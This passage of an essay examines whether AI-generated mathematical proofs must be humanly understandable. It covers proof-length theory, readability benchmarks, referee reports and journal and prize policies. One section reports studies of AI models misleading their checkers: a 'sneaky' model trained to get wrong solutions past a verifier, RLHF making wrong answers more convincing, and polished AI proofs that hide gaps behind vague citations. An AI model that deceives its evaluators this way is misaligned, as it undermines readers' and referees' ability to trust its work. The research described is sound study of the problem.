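The derivation works for any fixed set of axioms that can describe computer programs and that never proves a program stops when it doesn't. If some computable f guaranteed that every provable statement with n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols, a machine could decide whether any statement S is provable. It would count the symbols in S to get n, calculate f(n), write out every possible text up to that length, and run a proof checker on each. If none of the texts proved S, then S would have no proof at all, because a provable statement with n symbols would have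 a proof among them.

No machine can decide, for every statement, whether the axioms prove it. Such a machine could also decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible, by checking whether the statement "this program stops" is provable. If the program stops, the record of its run proves the statement. If it doesn't, the statement is false, and the axioms don't prove it.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a program D that checks whether D itself stops, then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong, so no such program exists. It follows that no machine can decide what is provable and that the function f does not exist.

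A fixed length limit, such as 10,000 pages for every theorem, fails because there are infinitely many theorems but only finitely many texts within that limit.

If a surveyable proof has to be short enough to read in a lifetime, some theorems have no surveyable proof from a given set of axioms. Anyone who accepts only proofs below some length must therefore reject some theorems that the axioms prove.

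The derivation proves that exceptions exist without identifying them, so it doesn't show that any particular theorem is one. The exceptions may be statements that no mathematician would ever want to prove. Wolfram's remark that almost no theorems have short proofs is true if one counts all possible theorems, but mathematicians don't choose which theorems to prove at random.

If a theorem already has a proof, a computer could in principle find the shortest one by checking every shorter text. This is infeasible in practice, because an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of just 1,000 characters, which is less than a page. A known proof only sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. The Riemann proof shrank enormously within days, and nobody knows whether a 100-page version exists. The Riemann hypothesis may be too deep for a short proof, but the theorem about proof lengths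 does not support that claim.

### Short proofs can be opaque too

A proof's length is a poor guide to how opaque it is. EQP's proof about Robbins's equation had about 15 steps and baffled people, while the 250-odd pages of the Feit–Thompson theorem are clear to the group theorists who have worked through them. Wolfram's derivation of a·b = b·a has 104 steps only because it proves lemmas once and then reuses them. Written out using only the original axiom, it would have 83,314 steps. Wolfram still finds the 104-step version hard to understand.

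It also isn't obvious how to measure a proof's length. Khamseh and Safareh could have split their proof into 35 cases instead of 62, but they would have needed 51 polynomials instead of 33. They chose the version with fewer polynomials, partly because the polynomials are the part a reader has to trust.

A concept that replaces many steps helps people most, as the colours did for the dominoes on the chessboard. In 1987 the logician George Boolos gave an extreme example, an argument that takes about a page if one may reason about collections of objects. If one may reason only about the objects themselves, the conclusion still follows, but the derivation would need more symbols than there are atoms in the universe.

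New axioms can have the same effect. Let A be a consistent set of axioms, and consider the statement "No proof of this statement from A is shorter than a million pages." If there were a shorter proof, checking it would itself give a proof from A that the statement is false. A would then prove both the statement and its negation, which a consistent set of axioms can't do. So there is no shorter proof, and the statement is true. A does prove it, but only at great length, for instance by checking every text of under a million pages and confirming that none is a proof of it.

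The argument in the last paragraph is much shorter than a million pages. It assumes that A is consistent, so it isn't a proof from A, because Kurt Gödel showed that axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. Adding "A is consistent" as an axiom makes the argument a proof. In 1936 Gödel announced a general result that moving to a stronger system can shorten the proofs of some theorems of the weaker system by as much as one likes. Lean already benefits from this to some extent, since its logic is strong enough to prove that ZFC is consistent.

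Each stronger system has its own theorems with unreasonably long proofs, so the problem never goes away completely. New axioms also have to be believable, because unlike lemmas they come without proofs. Wolfram tried the safer approach of treating theorems he had already proved as axioms. Adding a·b = b·a shortened one of his proofs from 56 steps to 18, and adding one more lemma shortened it to nine. Even then, he says, the steps were remarkably hard to follow.

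### When to ask for an explanation

The waits in this record run from nothing to a quarter of a century and counting.

| Result | Machine proof | Wait for a human account | What people gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, disproof | A proof that experts could read | None | Nine mathematicians' verification |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, refutation | A Lean proof | Days | Simpler proofs |
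| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | A paper with Lean code | 13 days | Links between known ideas |
| Robbins conjecture | About 15 steps | 3 months for the steps, about 5 years for a clearer notation | A proof that people can follow |
| Erdős discrepancy problem, C = 2 | 13 gigabytes | 19 months | A proof for every C, though not the number 1,161 |
| Three-colour formula | 685 polynomials | A few years | A proof by hand, and the pattern behind the formula |
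| Pythagorean triples, two colours | Almost 200 terabytes | 10 years | A reason, though not the number 7,825 |
| Wolfram's axiom | 307 steps | None yet after 25 years | – |

Requiring an explanation on the day of release would have excluded most of these results, and people now have a readable account of all but one. Any later deadline would be arbitrary. A ten-year deadline would have excluded the theorem about Pythagorean triples in May 2026 and readmitted it in September, although the 200-terabyte proof had not changed.

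A proof's size doesn't predict very well how long it will take people to understand it. The smallest proof in the table took longer to understand than the quasi-Riemann proof, and one with 307 steps has gone longer without being understood than one of 200 terabytes. It seems to matter more whether the proof uses ideas that somebody already has. Number theorists understood the quasi-Riemann proof in two weeks because it combined their own techniques. The Riemann proof also draws on existing number theory, which is a reason to expect people to understand it sooner than a solver's search, but it combines far more of that theory than the quasi-Riemann proof. Aaronson's guess that distilling it will take years looks reasonable.

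The record probably overstates how often opaque proofs are later understood. These eight cases are famous results, and people write papers about the famous results they have managed to explain. Nobody keeps a list of the minor machine proofs that no one has looked at again, and there must be many more of those since OpenAI's October release. Eight cases would be too few to give a reliable average even if they were a fair sample.

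It also matters whether people have come to understand the machine's own proof or have found a different one. Fitelson and Kauffman explained the proof that EQP had found. Tao and Leng found new proofs, and the solvers' files are still as opaque as before. If the machine's own proof must be intelligible, the Erdős and Pythagorean files still fail the requirement and probably always will. If the theorem only needs some intelligible proof, both theorems now meet the requirement. The second requirement makes more sense for someone who wants to understand mathematics, but it applies to what people know about a theorem, so it can't be a reason to reject the machine's proof.

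A critic could object that the explanation may never come, because people lose interest in explaining a theorem once everybody accepts it. Bessis says this happened to his own best theorem, and few young mathematicians wanted to learn the classification of finite simple groups after experts had declared it finished. But mathematicians kept looking for other proofs of the Robbins conjecture and the theorem about Pythagorean triples long after computers had settled both. In Leng's case, the explanation came from an AI system, after he had failed to get a more general result out of it. If that becomes common, readable proofs may soon be quick to find, and how long understanding takes will depend on whether anyone asks for such a proof and takes the time to read it.

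## Measuring how understandable a proof is

If AI systems can soon produce readable proofs on request, someone will have to decide which proofs are readable enough. A journal that required readability would need its editors to roughly agree on whether a given proof met the standard. They couldn't judge by length alone, since EQP's 15-step proof about Robbins's equation baffled people who could read much longer proofs.

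### A budget for each reader

In *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025), Runlong Yu of the University of Alabama and Xiaowei Jia of the University of Pittsburgh proposed a formal rule called the Human Understandability meta-axiom. It is "meta" because it applies to the files and texts that record proofs, and adds nothing to the axioms about numbers or sets. Roughly, it requires every proof to have a version that each reader can check with the resources they have and that stays close enough to the original.

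Each reader *a*, a person or a program, sets two limits. The budget β(a) is the most time, memory or mental effort the reader will spend, and the tolerance δ(a) is the most meaning the reader is willing to lose. A function D measures how much a simplified version differs from the original proof P. An operator Φ turns P into a version Φ(P) that takes at most c in time, memory or effort to check and differs from P by at most d. The rule holds if, for every reader and every proof, there are values c ≤ β(a) and d ≤ δ(a) for which the reader accepts the simplified version. The reader must also be able to accept a version after somebody regenerates the proof with newer software.

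One of Yu and Jia's examples is the solver's proof about colouring Pythagorean triples, which fills about 200 terabytes. If a reader were willing to read one megabyte, about as much text as a thick novel, Yu and Jia would give her a fragment of that size to check in full. They would replace the rest with cryptographic hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file and that change if anybody alters it. She would therefore check one part in 200 million of the proof. The hashes would let her confirm that the rest is the same file that other people's computers have checked, but not learn what it contains.

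Yu and Jia also suggest that a reader could ask for a rough summary of the central contradiction and leave the individual steps to machines. For this proof, the summary would presumably be that the solver went through every case and no colouring worked. Whether that is close enough to the original depends on D, and Yu and Jia acknowledge that there is no canonical way to measure closeness. The sentence "no colouring works" would pass under a loose enough measure, but only the full 200-terabyte proof would pass under a strict one. Without an agreed measure, nobody could say how close Leng's later proof of the same theorem is to the solver's.

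The definition of Φ also assumes that a suitable version of the proof exists for any budget and tolerance, but whether one exists is most of what one would want to find out. Yu and Jia concede that this assumption may fail for some proofs, in which case people could understand only part of mathematics. Because the rule covers every reader, one person with only an hour and no tolerance for omissions could make almost any long proof fail. The proposal is a good list of what a standard would have to specify, but an editor couldn't apply it as it stands.

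### How far mathematicians agree

An editor could instead ask experts, but they don't always agree even on whether a short proof is valid. For *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Matthew Inglis and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge the following argument from first-year calculus. The usual rule for integrating xᵏ gives xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1), which is undefined when k = −1. But adding the constant −1/(k + 1) gives (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), which approaches the correct answer, ln x, as k approaches −1.

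The author assumes without proof that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is true in this case. About a quarter of the mathematicians accepted the argument as a proof and the rest rejected it. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Most of those who accepted it kept their view after reading the objection, so they had apparently noticed the gap and thought an author could leave it unfilled.

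People who mark AI proofs have had to set different rules for different kinds of proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has a policy for olympiad solutions that treats a missing argument as a substantial fault unless a competent reader could easily supply it. Its policy for expert-level proofs treats the same omission as minor if the proof states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, even when the gap would be hard to fill.

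Agreement about style is more complicated. For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2015), Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how well each of 80 adjectives described it. The ratings varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Whether a mathematician found a proof beautiful was almost unrelated to whether she found it simple. A single "readability" score would therefore probably combine qualities that aren't correlated. Inglis and Aberdein also ran the survey, cited by Hanna and Larvor, in which opinions of one short proof fell into three camps.

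Mathematicians do much better when they compare proofs of the same statement. For *Mathematicians' Assessments of the Explanatory Value of Proofs* (2021), Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos, Inglis and colleagues showed 38 mathematicians pairs of proofs of one proposition and asked which was more explanatory. The researchers combined the answers into a ranking and found extremely high agreement. Such comparisons could help someone choose between two write-ups, but they are less useful for deciding whether to accept a proof, because the better of two proofs may still be bad, and a new machine proof often has no other proof to compare it with.

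### Testing the reader

Researchers can test what people learned from a proof instead of asking what they think of it. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues explain how to write such tests in *An Assessment Model for Proof Comprehension in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2012). Some of their questions are about single lines, such as what a term means or which earlier statement justifies a claim. For others, the reader has to summarise the whole proof, divide it into parts, try it on an example or use its method on another problem.

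For the colouring proof about dominoes, an examiner might ask a reader where the proof uses the fact that opposite corners have the same colour. To test transfer, the examiner might present the board with four squares missing from its top row. A reader who remembers only "62 squares, 31 dominoes" would get stuck. These questions come close to checking whether the reader has reconstructed the proof's plan, as Hamami and Morris would want.

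The result of a comprehension test depends on the reader as much as on the proof, so comparing two proofs requires two similar groups of readers. Somdev Roy, Inglis and Lara Alcock used this approach to compare two presentations of the same proof in *Multimedia Resources Designed to Support Learning from Written Proofs* (2017). Some undergraduates studied the proof on the page, and others studied it with a spoken commentary and animations that showed how the lines were connected. The two groups did about equally well on a test immediately afterwards, but the students with the commentary remembered less on a later test. Eye-movement recordings suggested that these students had put in less effort when the commentary wasn't playing.

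So the result can depend on when the test is given. The test is also hard to run on proofs at the research frontier. Comparing two accounts of the arithmetic bound in the Riemann proof this way would take dozens of number theorists who had seen neither account, and each would have to spend weeks studying one.

### ProofRank's five measures

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) replaced the human readers with AI judges. Their benchmark, ProofRank, uses 382 hard competition problems at high-school level. They tested it on 13 leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on two weaker systems as baselines. Two models' solutions to a problem count towards the quality ratings only if both are correct and complete.

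The first measure is conciseness. A strong model shortens each proof as much as it can without changing the logic, and the measure is the original word count divided by the new one. A lower ratio means the proof had less padding, regardless of its length. A 700-word solution that shrinks to 200 words has a ratio of 3.5, which is the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 2,000-word solution that shrinks to 1,900 has a ratio of about 1.05, so it counts as far more concise. Ratios within 10 per cent of each other count as a tie.

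An AI judge assesses computational ease and cognitive simplicity by reading two proofs and picking the better one. Computational ease means avoiding long algebra and case-checking. Cognitive simplicity means the argument is easy to follow because it uses familiar techniques and few surprising connections.

Diversity measures how much a model varies its methods. The model tries each problem four times, and an AI judge sorts the correct solutions by method. The score is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of correct solutions that use method i. Four solutions by one method score 0, two methods used twice each score 0.69, and four different methods score 1.39. Adaptivity, the last measure, is how often a model can give a correct proof when asked to use a particular method. The researchers collected 445 such requests from human solutions to 237 of the problems.

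They then converted the comparisons into ratings similar to chess ratings. On their scale, a model rated 400 points above another should win about 73 per cent of their comparisons.

Conciseness ratings span about 1,800 points, so the most concise model beats the wordiest nearly every time. Ratings for cognitive simplicity, the measure closest to what a journal would want, lie within 242 points across the 13 models, and the best model would beat the worst only 65 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B, a weak baseline that solved 8 per cent of the problems, was rated 1,324 on this measure, just below the top rating of 1,338. Either the models' correct proofs are about equally easy to follow, or this judge can't distinguish between them very well.

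The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was one of the 13 models and solved 41 per cent of the problems itself. Petrov and colleagues ran several checks on it, but a proof that is easy for a model to follow may not be easy for a person. AI judges can also overrate correctness, which should be simpler to judge than understandability. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI and human marks for university-level proofs and found four AI judges that inflated the average mark by 0.18 to 0.36, on a scale where human markers gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91.

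Adaptivity is the only measure for which Petrov and colleagues say a higher rating is always better. They don't claim this for the others, since an expert may want a short proof and a student a long one, and a proof full of calculation is less likely to skip a small but necessary step. That is sensible for someone choosing a model, but it means ProofRank has no pass mark.

They also asked 11 of the models to change their style, and most of the requests cost some accuracy:

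| Request | Median change in rating | Median change in accuracy | Accuracy of the worst-affected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make it easier to follow | +66 | −1.8 points | −14.7 points |
| Use less calculation | +250 | −2.3 points | −13.4 points |
| Be brief | +634 | −5.5 points | −15.6 points |
| Be very brief | +1,114 | −10.9 points | −31.7 points |

Asking for shorter proofs made them much worse, because models began to omit nontrivial steps or assert them without proof. Asking for an easier proof had little effect, good or bad.

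### What referees said about First Proof

Competition problems are very different from research problems. The mathematicians who run First Proof test AI systems on problems they and their colleagues have solved but not yet published, so that a system can't find the answer online. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in May and June with ten problems from ten areas of mathematics. The human solutions were at most eight pages long.

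The four AI systems tested were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil (from a team mostly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus), the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Princeton's Momus. The organisers ran all four systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Technical errors stopped ProofCouncil from producing a solution to one problem, leaving 39 solutions in total. Thirty experts refereed the solutions under animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, with two or three referees per solution.

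The possible verdicts were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the first two counted as a pass. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, including five judged essentially flawless. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

The grade depends very little on readability, as the organisers intended. They told referees to give any comprehensible and correct solution at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written. Readability has to be judged from the referees' comments.

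The comments on Problem 6, about a kind of lattice built from a tree, show that a proof can be correct but hard to understand. Two solutions were essentially flawless, but one referee found the arguments in the UCLA solution so interleaved and unmotivated that the proof was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another said that ChatGPT had followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". In the terms used for the chessboard proofs, an expert could follow the steps and, with some effort, survey the whole, but got little explanation.

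All four systems solved Problem 7 by showing that a certain space cannot always shrink to a point, so the referees could compare four correct write-ups of the same answer. One referee called ProofCouncil's "the closest facsimile to one that might be written by an actual mathematician", and ChatGPT's also did well. The referees agreed that the UCLA solution was not fit to publish. It was far too long, and it kept using the word "admissible" without defining it. Yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was the main model behind all three of these solutions, so the difference came from the harness or from luck. None of the four systems drew a picture, though topologists would expect one.

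Referees agreed less well about correctness. To test AI graders, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took the 39 solutions and dropped those from one error-ridden system, which left about 30. It then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. Some of the disagreements were probably between neighbouring grades, such as flawless and minor revisions, but applying a standard with a pass mark would require settling at least some of them.

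In the third batch, in October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition, although *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that four others received full marks. Scoring exposition separately thus shows that a system can solve most of the problems and still write very unevenly. The October problems and scoring were new, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from June.

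### Srivastava's problem

Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, one of First Proof's organisers, contributed a problem to the first batch in February. The problem asks for an inequality about a way of combining two polynomials with only real roots. In *First Proof* (2026), he describes an early attempt by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which spent three pages on standard facts, made a false claim and then asserted that the rest would follow. He writes that the sequence of steps made no sense to him.

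Within about a week, OpenAI's team had a correct proof, quite different from the one he and his co-authors had found. In *Finite Free Information Inequalities* (2026), he and his co-authors write that they have read OpenAI's proof and believe it, though they didn't check every line. They add that someone has since formalized it in Lean.

*Beauty Is a Trap?*, by the physicist Chad Orzel, describes a lecture by his former student Srivastava called "The Uncanny Valley of Proof". Srivastava accepted the AI proof as correct but used words like "repulsed" for his reaction to it. His own proof makes one big jump, to a different kind of mathematical object, and after that each step seems inevitable. Every step in the AI proof was legitimate, but his response to many of them was "Yes, you can do that, but why?" Poincaré's readers had the same complaint, because they found the order of the steps capricious.

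This was one expert comparing a stranger's proof with his own, so he was unlikely to be neutral. He didn't dislike AI proofs in general, since in the same lecture he praised one that solved a problem of Erdős. He said the key to that proof was to skip an opening move that mathematicians find attractive and work through less appealing techniques. Orzel wonders whether a taste for elegance makes people miss proofs. If so, using that taste as a standard would mean rejecting some useful proofs.

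In *Even more on AI and math*, a computer scientist describes a similar experience with a problem he posed in 2015. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, got a proof of more than seven pages from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the first attempt. It looked well written, and repeated questioning of the AI turned up no mistakes. But the computer scientist couldn't see the intuition or keep all the notation in his head, although this was his own research area. He found it easier to write his own two-page proof, which gave a slightly stronger result. He says it helped to know which answer to aim for.

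An expert tried to read the seven pages and gave up. This is better evidence of how understandable they were than a referee's score for the prose alone, which might have been good.

### When easy reading misleads

Clear writing can also hide a gap in a proof. Problem 8 in First Proof's second batch concerns geometric objects called tropical linear spaces. The referees found ChatGPT's solution lucid and readable, but it did not prove the most important step. Instead, it gave a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cited important books that had nothing to do with the claim. Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly saw solutions that gave careful detail in the routine parts and very little at the hardest point. Tao, who had warned about this kind of polish, told Live Science that AI arguments, right or wrong, "will always look convincing".

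An incorrect proof can be short and simple because it leaves out whatever made the problem hard. When Petrov and colleagues included incorrect solutions in ProofRank's comparisons, 18 of the 20 ratings for the five most accurate models fell, and 26 of the 32 for the other eight rose. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved 93 per cent of the problems, fell by 190 points for cognitive simplicity, and Qwen3.5-397B, which had solved 29 per cent, became the new leader.

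The danger is greater if developers train a model to score well on readability. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied such training in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school arithmetic problems and models now long outdated. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to check. So they also trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then retrained the verifier on solutions from both models and repeated the process.

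Over the rounds, people working under time limits got better at judging the helpful model's solutions. The helpful model also improved, but it stayed less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. Two years later, the requests for brevity in ProofRank similarly reduced accuracy, though the researchers changed only the instructions and not the training.

People got worse at spotting the sneaky model's mistakes as training went on. The researchers had asked that model to deceive, but deception can also arise without anyone asking for it. Later in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training on human approval had made a model's answers more convincing without making them more often correct. Their subjects had three to ten minutes to judge answers about a text or short computer programs, and they accepted more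 wrong ones from the model after its training than before. Neither experiment used research proofs or gave readers much time. An expert with a week to check a proof would surely do better, but a referee with forty AI manuscripts to review doesn't have a week for each.

The obvious precaution is to check correctness first and score readability only among correct proofs, as Petrov and colleagues do. This is easy with a formal proof, because the kernel's result doesn't depend on the prose. One model could then find the proof and another could write the explanation, so that requiring clarity wouldn't make the first model less accurate. Someone would still need to compare the explanation with the code. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper came with a valid Lean proof of a different argument from the one in the paper, and a referee who marked only the exposition would not have noticed the mismatch.

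## What journals, prizes and mathematical bodies require

Most written rules for mathematicians require a correct proof and a person who takes responsibility for it, and few mention understanding. The main exception comes from the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 4 December 2026, it said that human understanding of the new proof was still required.

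### An author who answers for the proof

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed.

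The declaration has 23 recommendations: 11 for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and research funders, and four for policymakers. Some, such as the call for governments to regulate the AI industry, have little to do with proofs. Those about proofs mostly concern responsibility. Mathematicians should say in each paper which automated tools they used, and referees should do the same in their reports. Authors should make refereeing easier by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs. Authors alone remain responsible for the correctness and adequacy of the arguments, and they shouldn't give an AI system credit or responsibility. Organisations should insist that results still go through peer review, since a press release or blog post can't replace it.

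None of the 23 recommendations requires anyone to understand a proof. The closest is that organisations should hold automated results to standards that fit their risks. The working group says these standards might include human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission. A society could therefore follow this recommendation by requiring formal verification without a human description.

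An author can take responsibility for a proof without understanding it, by relying on a proof assistant's kernel to check it. The working group's term "adequacy" could be read as ruling out arguments that nobody can explain, but the group doesn't say so explicitly. In a passage on values, it says that proofs give people an understanding of why their conclusions are true, but it doesn't make this a rule.

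The Leiden group wants specific people to take the credit and the blame. Alpöge meets the demand for an accountable human author, although he couldn't explain his proof from start to finish. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper meets it less well. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names the company as its author while acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

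The declaration binds nobody until a journal or society adopts it, though Alper and colleagues say that many journals already had guidelines on disclosing AI use. General publishing rules are similar. In January 2023 arXiv, the server where mathematicians post most of their papers before publication, told authors that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced, and that an AI tool should not be listed as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in all fields, took much the same position the following month. Neither policy requires authors to show that they could explain their work, as Tao's rule about giving an expert-level talk would.

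An older journal policy comes a little closer. While handling Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, the editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* set out how they would treat computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems. Referees would check the human part, which reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, in the traditional way. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they would examine what the authors had done to prevent errors.

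That policy suits the four-colour theorem better than the Riemann proof, because at the start of December nobody could have refereed the arithmetic bound in the traditional way.

### A correct proof of the right theorem

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but for decades nobody could prove that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four-dimensional spacetime. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that it is. The company gave the material to five experts, who kept it private while they checked it.

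The physicist David Gross, a Nobel laureate, chaired the committee. Arthur Jaffe, who with Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics in 1993, was an obvious choice because he and Edward Witten wrote the official description of the prize problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. Michael Douglas was already working on formal proofs in the subject, as the abstract of his talk *Formalization of QFT* shows. The other two members were Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

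Many mathematicians disliked the secrecy. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported on 5 November that the committee was under pressure to publish. The committee hoped to release the Lean code the following week, but the 1,147-page written proof would have to wait.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, committee members Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain what they examined. A computer could determine whether the formal proof was valid. The committee checked whether the definitions and formal statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean code agreed with the written treatment.

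On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem stating only that some quantum field theory exists in four dimensions, for example, would add nothing, because mathematicians have long had a rigorous quantum theory of particles that never interact. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

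The members also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. A kernel could not have detected this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it credits earlier work. The Leiden group had asked authors who use AI to search actively for the sources that made a result possible, and to say so in the paper if they can't trace them all.

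None of the tests the committee describes checked whether anyone could explain the proof. It accepted the theorem first and plans to hold meetings later to help people understand the new results. Hales and others who consider a reliable check sufficient would recommend something close to this.

The committee concluded from this experience that a short, fixed delay before release is useful, because readers then get the proof together with an account of what it establishes. But the members decided that a group shouldn't set such a policy for itself, and they want a professional society to lead an open discussion. In the meantime, they released all the OpenAI material they still held, marking each item as unassessed.

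### A text, or code, that people can read

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, would ask for more than the committee did. In the lecture slides *A conversation on professional norms in mathematics*, she proposes that mathematicians should not count an AI-generated text as a proof unless it meets two conditions:

1. It comes both in ordinary language and as a computer formalization of all its definitions, theorems and proofs.
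2. A proof assistant has accepted the formalization, and human experts have refereed both versions.

Riehl edits a journal in a field where papers tend to be long, technical and hard to referee. Her main reason for her norm is that AI-generated mathematics always looks good and often is, but one small error can turn a true conclusion into a false one. She thinks mathematics has largely escaped the replication crisis in other sciences because any reader can in principle reproduce a proof, and because human mathematicians are careful about claiming to have one. Large numbers of plausible machine proofs would strain both safeguards. She accepts that her norm would slow progress in the near term.

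By her norm, the Lean code that Alpöge released isn't a proof, because it came without an ordinary-language version. More than half of OpenAI's October papers also fail, because they had no complete formal proof. The Navier–Stokes paper had both versions, but they contain different arguments, which a referee comparing them should have noticed.

Her reasons support some of these verdicts better than others. The risk of a hidden error in the prose is a good reason to demand Lean code, but not to demand prose from someone who already has Lean code that several kernels accept. Riehl needs a different argument for requiring prose, and her slides contain one early in the lecture, where she quotes Thurston's plea for mathematicians to put far more effort into communicating ideas. Her norm makes the most sense as two demands, one for reliability and one for communication, and a proof could fail the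 second even if nobody doubted the theorem.

She also can't expect referees to read all the code. Referees of Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups could check the definitions in the statement, but would have to rely on the kernel to check the rest.

Mathlib already applies a standard of readability to its code. Its reviewers consider whether a definition is general enough, whether a result duplicates one already in the library, and whether the documentation will let a stranger find and use it. They require that it be clear how to use a theorem, but they are less strict about whether its proof explains anything. They normally welcome a tactic that finishes a proof in one line, although a reader may learn nothing from it.

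Large AI-generated libraries usually lack this sort of care. Axiom's code is about 17 times as long as Mathlib. Ten days before Axiom's code was released, seven experienced Lean users explained on Xena why they feared a rush to produce such code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say they would like nearly all of mathematics to be formalized, and expect AI to do much of the work. But they think a formal proof isn't worth much if nobody uses it.

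Avigad and colleagues give an example from sphere packing. The company Math Inc. used AI to produce a formal proof of the 8-dimensional result while another team was still writing one. That team tried to clean up the company's code, decided it wasn't worth the effort, and discarded it. The team then rewrote the proof themselves, with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also doubt that Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem has much lasting value. Buzzard's own version follows a more modern proof.

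Avigad and colleagues say that a bad formalization of known results is worse than none, because it could discourage people from making a good one and use up funding that won't be available again. That seems too strong for theorems whose published proofs contain mistakes. The errors that Axiom's agents found in the literature on finite simple groups would have been worth knowing about even if nobody had kept the code. The complaint is much more persuasive for a theorem nobody doubted, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof of the new Navier–Stokes result mostly incomprehensible, and they treat the code for it differently because it gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

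They don't object to AI as such, and they praise OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's work on the density of the zeta function's zeros, because both helped people understand something and other mathematicians then built on them.

### An argument that people understand

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, dated September 2018, the institute will consider a solution only if it appeared at least two years earlier in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

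The institute decides for itself whether a solution is generally accepted. It may consider articles and books in which independent researchers discuss the solution, conferences about it, and other awards. If it decides that the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area. The institute doesn't explain its decisions to the people whose work it evaluates, and its records stay closed for 50 years unless its boards agree to open them.

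The rules don't mention understanding. If mathematicians accepted a solution only because Lean had checked it, one could argue that it met the third condition. But the evidence the institute looks for includes papers that discuss the proof, which makes this harder to argue. Hundreds of papers may use the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem without discussing its proof, and people can't write many good papers about a proof they don't follow.

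The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, calls Alpöge's announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and says that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It adds that the principles behind the rules concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Acceptance of the Riemann hypothesis didn't come from understanding, but the institute has sole authority to interpret its rules, so its view of acceptance is the one that counts for the prize.

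Two days earlier, the Israeli newspaper *Globes* had reported that the institute was struggling to decide whether a mathematician who relied on Claude should get the money. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules predate the age of AI.

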